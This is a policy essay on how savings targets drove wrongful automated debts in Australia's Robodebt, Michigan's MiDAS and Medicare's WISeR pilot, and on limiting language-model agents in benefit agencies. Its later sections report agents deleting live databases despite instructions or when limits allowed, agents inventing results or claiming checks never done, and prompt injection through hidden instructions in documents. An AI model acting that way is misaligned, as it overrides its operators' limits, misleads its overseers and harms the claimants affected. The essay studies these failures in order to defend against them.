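Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to save billions of dollars by finding people who had under-reported their earnings and been overpaid benefits as a result. The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, compared the income people had reported with tax office data. Where the two differed, its software could spread the tax office figure evenly over the period, a method called income averaging. Suppose a person earned A$26,000 in the first six months of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the rest. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 without earnings, and so creates a debt for benefits the person was entitled to.

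A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later made 57 recommendations. Several concern the budget, because the government had counted on the savings before DHS had tested the method. According to a summary of the commission's report, the minister for social services put the scheme forward as a budget measure in 2015, and DHS began it as a pilot that year.

The forecast also depended on removing staff. The commission described automating most of the process as "critical to achieving the predicted savings", in a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group. Compliance officers had previously worked on these cases and used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. The software applied averaging whenever someone did not supply other evidence that DHS accepted, and it could add a 10% penalty. Bringing the officers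 back would have prevented many wrongful debts, but the savings forecast would no longer have held.

DHS is usually estimated to have done about 20,000 of these checks a year by hand. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. Not every notice led to a debt, but DHS could not have corrected errors on that scale. If its staff could have reopened about 385 cases a week, as many as they used to check, and half the notices were wrong, the volume cap formula would have allowed about 770 notices a week.

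In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the proposed use of averaging did not fit social security law, but the budget proposal went ahead without a change in the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS accepted each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. In 2018, outside lawyers also advised against the method, in a draft that the department never had them finalise. The commission's head, Catherine Holmes, criticised how far public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", quoted in InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

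Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview held by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the inquiry, said the scheme had claimed A$1.76 billion in debts from about 526,000 people (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). InDaily reports that more than A$750 million was wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reports a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

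| Control | Status under Robodebt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | Absent | Notices grew from a limited release to more than 20,000 a week |
| Limits on old debts | Weakened | The scheme reached back to 2010–11, and a 2016 budget savings law removed a six-year limit on suing for debts |
| Notice before a debt | Existed, but weak | People could send evidence, but silence could lead to a debt |
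| Official's decision | Removed | Software applied averaging automatically in most cases |
| Standing outside audit | Absent | The commission asked the government to consider creating an auditor for automated decisions |
| Error budget or control chart | Apparently absent | DHS published no error rate at which it would stop |
| Legal advice | Overridden | The scheme began and continued despite warnings |
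| Appeals | Existed, but contained | Tribunal members cancelled individual debts while the scheme continued |
| Automatic halt | Absent | The government stopped averaging only when it faced defeat in court |

Tribunal members had no stake in the savings but could cancel only the debt in the case they were hearing, while the ministers and senior officials who could have stopped the whole scheme had promised those savings.

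### Michigan's fraud penalties

Income from penalties can create the same pressure as a target. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for claimants whose information did not match their employer's. The agency could then accuse them of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015).

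The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed. It published the number of cases and the 85% reversal rate shown in the table below, and WKAR (2017) reported the overall reversal rate. These figures imply the reversal rate for cases that staff had handled.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
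| Staff, after the software flagged the case | 22,589 | About 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

Critics often quote a higher figure of 93% from the state's first review, reported by Michigan Public (2016). That review covered only some of the cases the software had decided alone. A reversal also does not always mean the claimant owed nothing, since some people had been overpaid without intending to cheat.

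Staff involvement roughly halved the reversal rate, but the rate remained very high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained why in its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversed cases with some staff involvement, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, much as DHS had averaged annual ones. Staff had mostly failed to question the software's method.

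The fund that received most of the fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a December 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database. The week the first review came out, Michigan's legislature passed a bill to take $10 million from the fund to balance the state budget. Some of the growth predated MiDAS or came from real fraud, and the growth does not prove that officials kept the system running for the money. But the state gained from each wrongful accusation until somebody overturned it, and the state eventually refunded $20.8 million.

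### Paying reviewers from the treatment they refuse

In January 2026, CMS began paying private companies a share of the spending they prevent in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Under a pilot called WISeR, doctors in six states can ask for approval before giving certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. One company in each state reviews the requests, and CMS encourages it to use AI. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

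CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each refusal:

**payment = usual cost of the treatment × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The earlier denial rate is the share of claims for a treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. Accounting for this rate keeps companies from being paid for savings that Medicare was already making. If a treatment usually costs Medicare $1,000 and the earlier denial rate was 10%, a company with a good quality score earns $225 for refusing a claim and nothing for approving one.

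The quality multiplier is a weak restraint. It falls from 100% to 95% for a middling score and to 90% for the worst, which would reduce the $225 to $202.50. A company could make up for the worst score by refusing 12% more requests.

Other safeguards are stronger. A clinician must confirm every refusal, and CMS audits the companies' decisions, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, but the company receives at most one payment per patient for a given treatment and must pay for every review. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. From July 2026, doctors with at least 10 requests and a 90% approval rate could become exempt from review.

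CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before calculating the final payment, so that doctors have time to resubmit. It pays nothing for a refusal the company has reversed by then, and takes the payment back if a later appeal succeeds. But it may pay half the projected amount in advance, before the resubmission period ends and without adjusting for quality.

These measures work best when doctors or patients challenge refusals. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests worth $225 each, and doctors or patients get 60 of the refusals overturned. The company keeps $9,000 for the other 40. To remove that gain, CMS would have to charge it $150 for each overturned refusal (60 × $150 = $9,000). If doctors or patients got only 10 overturned, the charge would have to be $2,025 each. CMS could instead audit a random sample of unchallenged refusals and deduct the estimated number of wrongful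 ones.

### WISeR's first results

In the pilot's first six months, patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The researchers compared health records from those states with records from the rest of the country. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

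The review requirement probably caused the drop. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) notes that treatments CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change. But the researchers could not tell whether the care patients lost was wasteful or necessary. A company receives its share either way, unless someone gets the refusal overturned.

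CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies in the first three months, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the required three. CMS also questioned a pattern of refusals in Washington state and threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company after it missed a deadline. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed problems with the launch and said they had fixed most or all of them. The warnings do not show that anyone went without necessary treatment.

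CMS was therefore willing to confront its contractors, but the public learned about it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. The records also contain reports of harm to patients, according to the group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. CMS should also publish an estimate of how many denials were wrongful, because the total doesn't show this.

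Congress did not get to review the WISeR pilot in advance either. GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. Opponents had another opportunity in early December because government funding was due to expire on 11 December.

### Why agencies still need targets

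Without a savings target, an agency may do too little about improper payments, because checking claims is expensive and unpopular, and the taxpayers who would benefit never see the individual cases. Moura (2025), in *CMS launches 6-year model to curb wasteful Medicare spending with AI-driven reviews*, reports CMS's estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit. Unnecessary treatment can also harm patients, so refusing it may help them as well as the budget.

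Weak checks also lost Michigan money. After its false accusations, the state paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. Federal money covered 97% of the loss, so the state had little financial reason to prevent it, though the rush to pay people who had lost their jobs also mattered. Such money is hard to recover, and the Foundation for Government Accountability's *Michigan’s Unemployment System Is Broken* reports that the state had recovered less than 15% of its earlier improper payments. The foundation campaigns for tighter welfare rules, but its figure supports checking claims before paying them.

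These are good reasons to set a target for checking claims, but not for how many people an agency must find at fault. The invented agency could promise to compare 50,000 records a week and investigate every serious mismatch within a month. Its staff would have to do the work to meet that target, but they would meet it whether or not the people they investigated owed money.

A finance ministry will still want a savings forecast to plan its budget, but it can treat the forecast as an estimate that changes with the evidence. The Robodebt commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department to test. It also wanted each budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law, and to include any legal advice on that. HMRC's forecast for its Child Benefit checks would have been better if its assumptions had been documented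 and tested in this way, and if the estimate had been revised when managers moved the payroll check.

### Counting wrongful decisions as a cost

An agency should count savings only after an audit. Suppose the hypothetical agency sends notices demanding $6 million in a faulty week, and a random audit finds that 20% of them are wrongful. It should count at most $4.8 million, and nothing from notices that are still open to challenge. The agency would then get no credit for its mistakes, but it would still record more savings by continuing than by halting, since a halted week brings in nothing.

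To change that, the agency has to subtract wrongful debts as a cost:

**score = correct debts − (weight × wrongful debts)**

With a weight of five, each wrongly demanded dollar cancels five correct ones.

| | Ordinary week | Faulty week | Halted week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts demanded | $6 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Correct debts | $5.88 million | $4.8 million | $0 |
| Wrongful debts | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $0 |
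| Score | $5.28 million | −$1.2 million | $0 |

The manager now scores higher by halting in the faulty week. But with this weight, the score falls below zero only when more than about 17% of debts are wrongful. For the score to fall below zero at the agency's 3% tolerance, the weight would have to be about 32 (0.97 ÷ 0.03). That weight would be hard to defend as an estimate of the harm from an ordinary wrongful debt, so the agency needs a separate rule for halting as well as a better score.

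The score should also include underpayments and, unlike SNAP's penalties, wrongful denials.

### Who should hold the halt

The power to halt should belong to someone whose pay, budget and promotion do not depend on the savings. That person needs to receive the audit results directly and be able to stop the service that posts the notices. An ombudsman is independent enough but can usually only investigate and recommend. The Robodebt commission recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information. Whoever has the power to halt would need at least those powers from the start.

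An official who loses nothing when savings are lost might halt the system too readily. This risk is small for debt notices, because delaying them does little harm, but the same official should not be able to halt benefit payments alone. The agency could limit any halt on debt notices to five working days unless the official publishes reasons for extending it.

The finance ministry should also lower the target automatically during a halt. For the invented agency, each halted week would reduce the $300 million target by about $5.8 million. Managers would have no reason to hurry the restart or send extra notices afterwards. The ministry can add the money back once the agency has checked the delayed notices and sent the correct ones.

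Finally, the agency should publish its savings and its wrongful decisions in the same table and equally often. If it announced $90 million in debts after 15 faulty weeks, readers would also see that about $18 million of that was wrongful. The Robodebt commission recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An expert could then have found the fault without an audit, by seeing that the software spread a year's pay evenly across 26 fortnights.

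## Applying the limits to language-model agents in public agencies

An expert could have spotted Robodebt's mistake by reading its formula, but an AI agent has no such formula to publish. Its actions depend on its instructions, the documents in a case and a language model that even its developers cannot fully explain. Some ways of finding mistakes therefore work less well for an agent, so an agency has to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

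### What agencies use agents for

In most published uses of language models in government, the model finds information or drafts text and an official makes the decision. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes three waves of AI in US state benefit agencies: fraud detection, then chatbots for claimants, then tools that help staff decide claims. One state said its system had taught itself all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Ho and colleagues warn that states have hardly tested these tools. Federal rules require civil servants to decide benefit claims, but are unclear about how much of the work software may do.

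The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends agents mainly for narrow internal tasks, such as checking whether an application is complete. It distinguishes several levels of autonomy, which might look like this for debt notices:

| What the agent may do | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Find someone's payslips and summarise them | It opens or reveals files it did not need |
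| Draft | Write a notice for an official to check and send | The official approves it without checking |
| Act within limits | Send demands of up to $300 | It sends many small wrongful demands |
| Change its own plan | Contact employers and revise the debt as they reply | It takes a step that nobody expected |

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks. They found fairly strong evidence for tools that only read and diagnose, but much less for agents that make changes. An agency that lets an agent send notices is therefore going beyond the best-tested uses.

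It can also do so by accident. In an example from the Canadian guide, an agent drafts replies to the public and passes each case to the right team. Some of those steps automatically mark a case as resolved, so the agent starts closing cases that nobody has dealt with. The guide's solution is to give the agent no permission to change a case's status, pause it if it tries, and give staff a tested way to reopen cases.

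An agency should classify an agent by the most serious outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision, which OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect". A cursory approval does not count as an independent decision, so if an official spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 draft notices, the agency should treat the notices as automated decisions.

### What governments recommend

The Government of Canada bases its guide on two principles. Bounded autonomy means limiting an agent's data, tools and permissions before it starts work. Recoverability means that staff can pause the agent and return its work to a safe state, using a log that the agent cannot alter. The guide recommends that a person review any step that sends, approves or spends something, unless the effect is small and trivially easy to reverse.

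*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its US, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, is stricter. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out using them for debt notices, and probably for reading benefit files, which contain a lot of sensitive information. The guidance also suggests looking for lower-risk solutions, including dropping low-value processes.

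Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 as a guide for businesses, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 20 May. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that, after feedback from more than 60 companies, the update expands the advice on human accountability, technical controls and the risks of several agents working together.

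### Ceilings and running totals

A weekly cap on notices works for an agent much as it does for other software. But an agent may also be able to issue refunds, change repayment plans or share files, and a cap on notices covers none of these. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose two limits for agents that deal with customers:

**size of one action ≤ ceiling for a single action**

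**size of all actions in the past period, added together ≤ running total**

The agent refers anything above the ceiling to a person, and stops acting alone if its running total exceeds the limit. Actions that involve no money, such as suspending an account, count towards the limits according to a severity scale. People outside the team that owns the agent set both limits. Neither limit depends on the agent's confidence, because a confident agent can still be wrong. Aldridge and Krawciw call this "bounded action authority", but they have not tested it.

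The hypothetical agency would need a running total of the demands made on each person, so that an agent could not split a large debt into small demands. It would also need a total for all the programme's agents. Ten agents that could each demand $30,000 a week could demand $300,000 between them, and they might all go wrong at once if they shared a language model.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested a running budget in a simulation of customer service. Before each action, a separate program calculates a charge based on how much harm the action could do and deducts it from the budget. If too little is left, the agent has to do something safer, such as draft the refund for a person to approve. The simulation had only five cases, including a routine return and a suspected fraud. It counted wrongly refused requests as losses, so a system that blocked everything would still have shown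 losses.

| Limit in the simulation | Share of actions allowed, weighted by seriousness | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Cap on each action only | 75% | $287 |
| Running budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Running budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Running budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Running budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The budget of 700 allowed slightly more than the cap on each action did, but with about half the loss. The budget of 1,000 was too high to prevent anything. The losses depend on the values Chen chose, so the figures support using a running total, but an agency can't use them to decide where to set the limit.

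Chen also showed how splitting an action can defeat a ceiling. With a budget of 500, the program blocked a $500 refund because its charge was 675. But it allowed ten $50 coupons, because each was small enough to carry no charge. Chen corrected this by basing the charge on the total:

**charge = 1.5 × (total paid − $50)**

Ten coupons now cost 1.5 × $450 = $675, the same as the single refund. If the program checked them one at a time, the first seven would fit within the budget and the customer would receive $350. Chen's program therefore calculates the cost of the whole set before paying any of it. An agency often won't know what an agent will do next month, so it should cap the running total at an amount it could afford to pay out in error.

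Agents can also repeat work endlessly. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, consider a process in which a later step can send work back to an earlier one, and calculate the most attempts it could make:

**maximum attempts = attempts allowed across all steps × (repairs allowed + 1)**

Suppose an agent gathers records, calculates a debt, drafts a letter and checks it, with three attempts at each step. That allows 12 attempts, or 36 if the agent may send the case back twice. The limit on repairs has to apply to the whole case, because if each step had its own limit, a case could go back and forth between two steps forever.

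### Keeping the limits outside the model

An agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions, and OpenAI describes instructions as a weak defence on their own. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live company database despite an instruction to make no changes. Replit responded by separating live databases from the ones its agent uses for development, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

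Chen tested a limit of this kind by asking three language models to do two tasks on a working database: retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and delete records that looked out of date. The models could only propose changes, because a separate program controlled access to the database. When the limit was set low, that program prevented the loss in all 30 runs. Since the program was ordinary code applying a fixed limit, the result mainly confirms that the code worked.

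After the program refused a proposal, the models made between 1 and 2.4 further restricted proposals on average, depending on the model and the task. When Chen raised the budget enough to allow the deletion of the table, two models deleted it in all five runs and the third deleted it in two. An agency therefore can't rely on a model to avoid destructive actions that a generous limit allows.

Permissions need to be narrow as well as external. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. A benefits agency could limit the damage by giving its agent permission to read one person's file and prepare one notice,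 then withdrawing that permission.

Software does not always enforce the limits written for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own catalogue of agent software that could pass bad work, although the code had already been reviewed. They also found six written limits that nothing enforced. Some checks passed when the thing they were meant to check was missing. In a benefits agency, a search for notices without evidence would find none if an agent had deleted all the notices. Staff should test each limit by trying to break it, for example by having a copy of the system attempt to send the 1,001st notice.

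### When people approve everything

An official's approval may not catch whatever the limits miss, because people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission before most actions by default. Users approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show that users were careless.

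Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Using both the testers and the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. Anthropic was defending a change to its product, and the testers had no real project to protect. A benefits official might do better with familiar cases. But if officials caught only 13.6% of the 200 wrongful notices that the faulty data match produces each week under the cap, about 173 would still go out.

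People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests, though this does not show that they rejected the right plans. The difference suggests that an official's time would be better spent examining the agent's method for a batch of notices, then fully re-examining a sample, than clicking "approve" 1,000 times.

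Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were watching its work. A programmer can watch an agent work on one project, but an official could not watch one handle 1,000 people's cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that human checks may become impractical at high volumes.

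### What an agency can undo

Most of what agents do now seems reversible. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Of all the actions, 73% had some human involvement and 80% had at least one safeguard. But Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and nearly half were software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work. Even at 0.8%, an agent that took 50 steps on each of 5,000 cases a week would take 2,000 irreversible actions a week.

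Chen sorts actions partly by how hard they are to reverse, and gives the riskier ones a safer substitute. A benefits agency could adapt the idea like this:

| Action | What the agency can undo | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a file | The note, by marking it withdrawn | None needed |
| Change an address or a debt | The change, if the system keeps the old entry | Show the change without making it |
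| Erase a record | The loss, if there is a backup | Log the request |
| Make a large payment or deduction | The amount, if it can recover or refund the money | Draft it for approval |
| Send a letter or share a file | Nothing, though it can send a correction | Refer it to an official |

The agency could make letters partly reversible by having its mail service hold them until the next morning. It can't take back information that an agent has already revealed. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply does not stop it from reading sensitive records or revealing them in some other way. The agency should therefore limit how many files an agent can open, since an agent that handles 40 cases a day has no reason to open 4,000 files.

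An agent may also base later steps on an earlier mistake. Suppose it wrongly changes someone's address, sends a debt notice there and receives no reply. It might then treat the silence as agreement and start deductions. Restoring the old address would not stop the deductions. The log needs to show which later actions depended on the address, so that staff can reverse those too.

### Why audits and control charts work less well

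Control charts work best when a system stays the same until something goes wrong, but an agent can give different answers to the same case on different days. Suppose it misreads a certain type of payslip one time in five. A single test with such a payslip would miss the problem 80% of the time. Test cases therefore need repeating, and ten attempts would give an 89% chance of seeing at least one error.

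The agency could not correct past mistakes by rerunning the cases either. If that agent had handled 5,000 of these payslips, about 1,000 of the resulting debts would be wrong. A rerun would get about 200 of those wrong again and introduce errors into about 800 of the 4,000 debts that had been correct. It is safer to have the agent find the figures and a rule engine calculate the debt. The agency can then rerun the calculation exactly and needs to check only the figures.

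The company that supplies the language model can also release an update that alters every agent using it, so Aldridge and Krawciw recommend recording the model's version with every decision. They also simulated a fraud-detection system whose behaviour changed after retraining. It still refused about 12.5% of payments, and losses from fraud barely changed. But the share of honest customers it refused rose from 11% to 25% in one group and fell to 5% in the other.

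Neither of those overall figures triggered an alarm in the 200 batches after the change. A third measure, based on how far each wrong decision was from the right one, triggered an alarm after 13 batches. This measure requires knowing the correct answers, which can take weeks for real payments. An agency that watched only its overall error rate could miss a similar shift between groups of claimants.

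Replacing the model can also change how much damage an agent does. Chen gave three models the same four database tasks, with 30 runs of each task and no limits. At the values Chen set, the average loss ranged from $988 to $1,226 across the models. The models with the lowest and highest losses both came from OpenAI, so models from the same supplier may not behave alike. The gap was modest, but an agency can't assume that an error rate measured with one model will hold for the next.

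The hypothetical agency would need about 1,000 audits to measure a 2% error rate to within 0.9 percentage points, which would take its reviewers five weeks. During that time, the old model could keep sending the notices while the new one only drafted them for the same cases, so that each review could check both. The contract should also prevent the supplier from changing the model without telling the agency first.

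Agents that work well alone may still cause problems in a group. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system in which some agents produce invented results after a partial failure, and other agents accept those results as true.

In a benefits agency, one agent might record that it had checked a payslip it never opened, and another might then calculate a debt from the unchecked figure. The agency should test its agents together as well as separately, and have the second agent read the payslip itself.

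People can also deliberately mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document in the hope that the agent will follow them. A random audit is poor at finding these attacks because very few cases may be affected. If five of the agency's 5,000 weekly files contained hidden instructions, an audit of 200 would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them.

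Anthropic commissioned a test in which an outside firm tried 72 of these attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models using Anthropic's automated check, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. OpenAI has since updated that check. An agency should still assume that an attack will eventually succeed, and should not let an agent that reads outside documents also send notices without approval.

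Finally, an agent can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Aldridge and Krawciw describe the case of Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount after travelling, and linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt relied on the answer, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A busy auditor could be misled in the same way, which is another reason for auditors to reach their own answer before reading the agent's.

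### Stopping an agent

Audits take days, but the agency knows immediately when its software blocks something an agent tries to do. A sudden rise in blocked actions is therefore a useful trigger for a halt. A single blocked action is not enough, because some are routine. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the company Gusto include at least one.

Claude Code goes back to asking for the user's approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session. This approach would work poorly for debt notices, because the people deciding may already be tired of approving requests. An agency should instead pause the case and give it to an official who has not been reviewing the agent's requests.

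Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed, but not tested, halts of increasing severity for networks of agents. If activity rose suddenly, software would first slow down or restrict the agents responsible. In more serious cases, it would pause everything non-essential until someone found the cause. At the invented agency, three blocked actions might pause one case, while a doubling of blocked actions across all cases might stop the mail service.

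A halt also has to reach any work that the agent has passed on to other agents. OpenAI recommends ending the agent's current tasks, issuing no new permissions and checking that the old ones no longer work. The Government of Canada wants the off switch to be outside the agent, and wants staff to pause any agent that no longer has a clear owner. An agency should rehearse a halt and time it, because if its agents send 125 notices an hour, a switch that takes 20 minutes to work lets about 40 more go out.

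### Letting agents audit every case

Agents might also greatly improve monitoring, because they could check every decision instead of a sample. Unlike the testers, the automated check in Anthropic's experiment did not get worse during long sessions. Agencies are also short of people. Ho and colleagues report that US unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level during the pandemic, far faster than any agency could hire.

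Suppose an AI auditor checks all 5,000 of the invented agency's weekly notices before they go out. It catches 80% of wrongful notices but also flags 5% of correct ones.

| | Ordinary week | Faulty week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful notices flagged | 80 of 100 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Correct notices flagged | 245 of 4,900 | 200 of 4,000 |
| Total flagged | 325 | 1,000 |

The number flagged each day would rise from about 65 to 200, so the agency would notice the fault on the first day instead of the fourth. The benefit could be even greater for small groups. If half of the 100 notices to people who work across a border became wrongful, the auditor would flag about 43 of them instead of the usual six or seven. A random audit of 200 notices would include only about four from that group.

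These numbers hold only if the auditor can recognise the error. If it relied on the same faulty data match as the notices, it would treat the 900 extra wrongful notices like correct ones and flag about 325 notices in the faulty week, as usual. Officials who checked a random sample of 200 notices by contacting employers would still find about 40 wrongful ones.

Using a model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

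An auditor can also look better than it is if the agency tests it only on familiar errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the faulty checks in their software, and the repaired versions caught all 209 planted errors. When the researchers planted new kinds of errors, the same checks missed 23.3% of them. These were preset software checks rather than AI auditors, but an agency would face the same problem if it kept reusing old test cases.

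Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that adding an AI check to a fixed one can't let more bad work through if the work must pass both. The AI auditor should therefore be able to hold a notice but never release one that another control has stopped. If its false alarms held 245 correct notices for a week, the delay would cost the invented agency less than $300 in interest.

Staff time is a tighter limit. At 5,000 notices a week, the auditor would flag 325 even in an ordinary week, more than the 200 that staff can review. Under a cap of 1,000, it would flag about 65, leaving staff time to review another 135 chosen at random.
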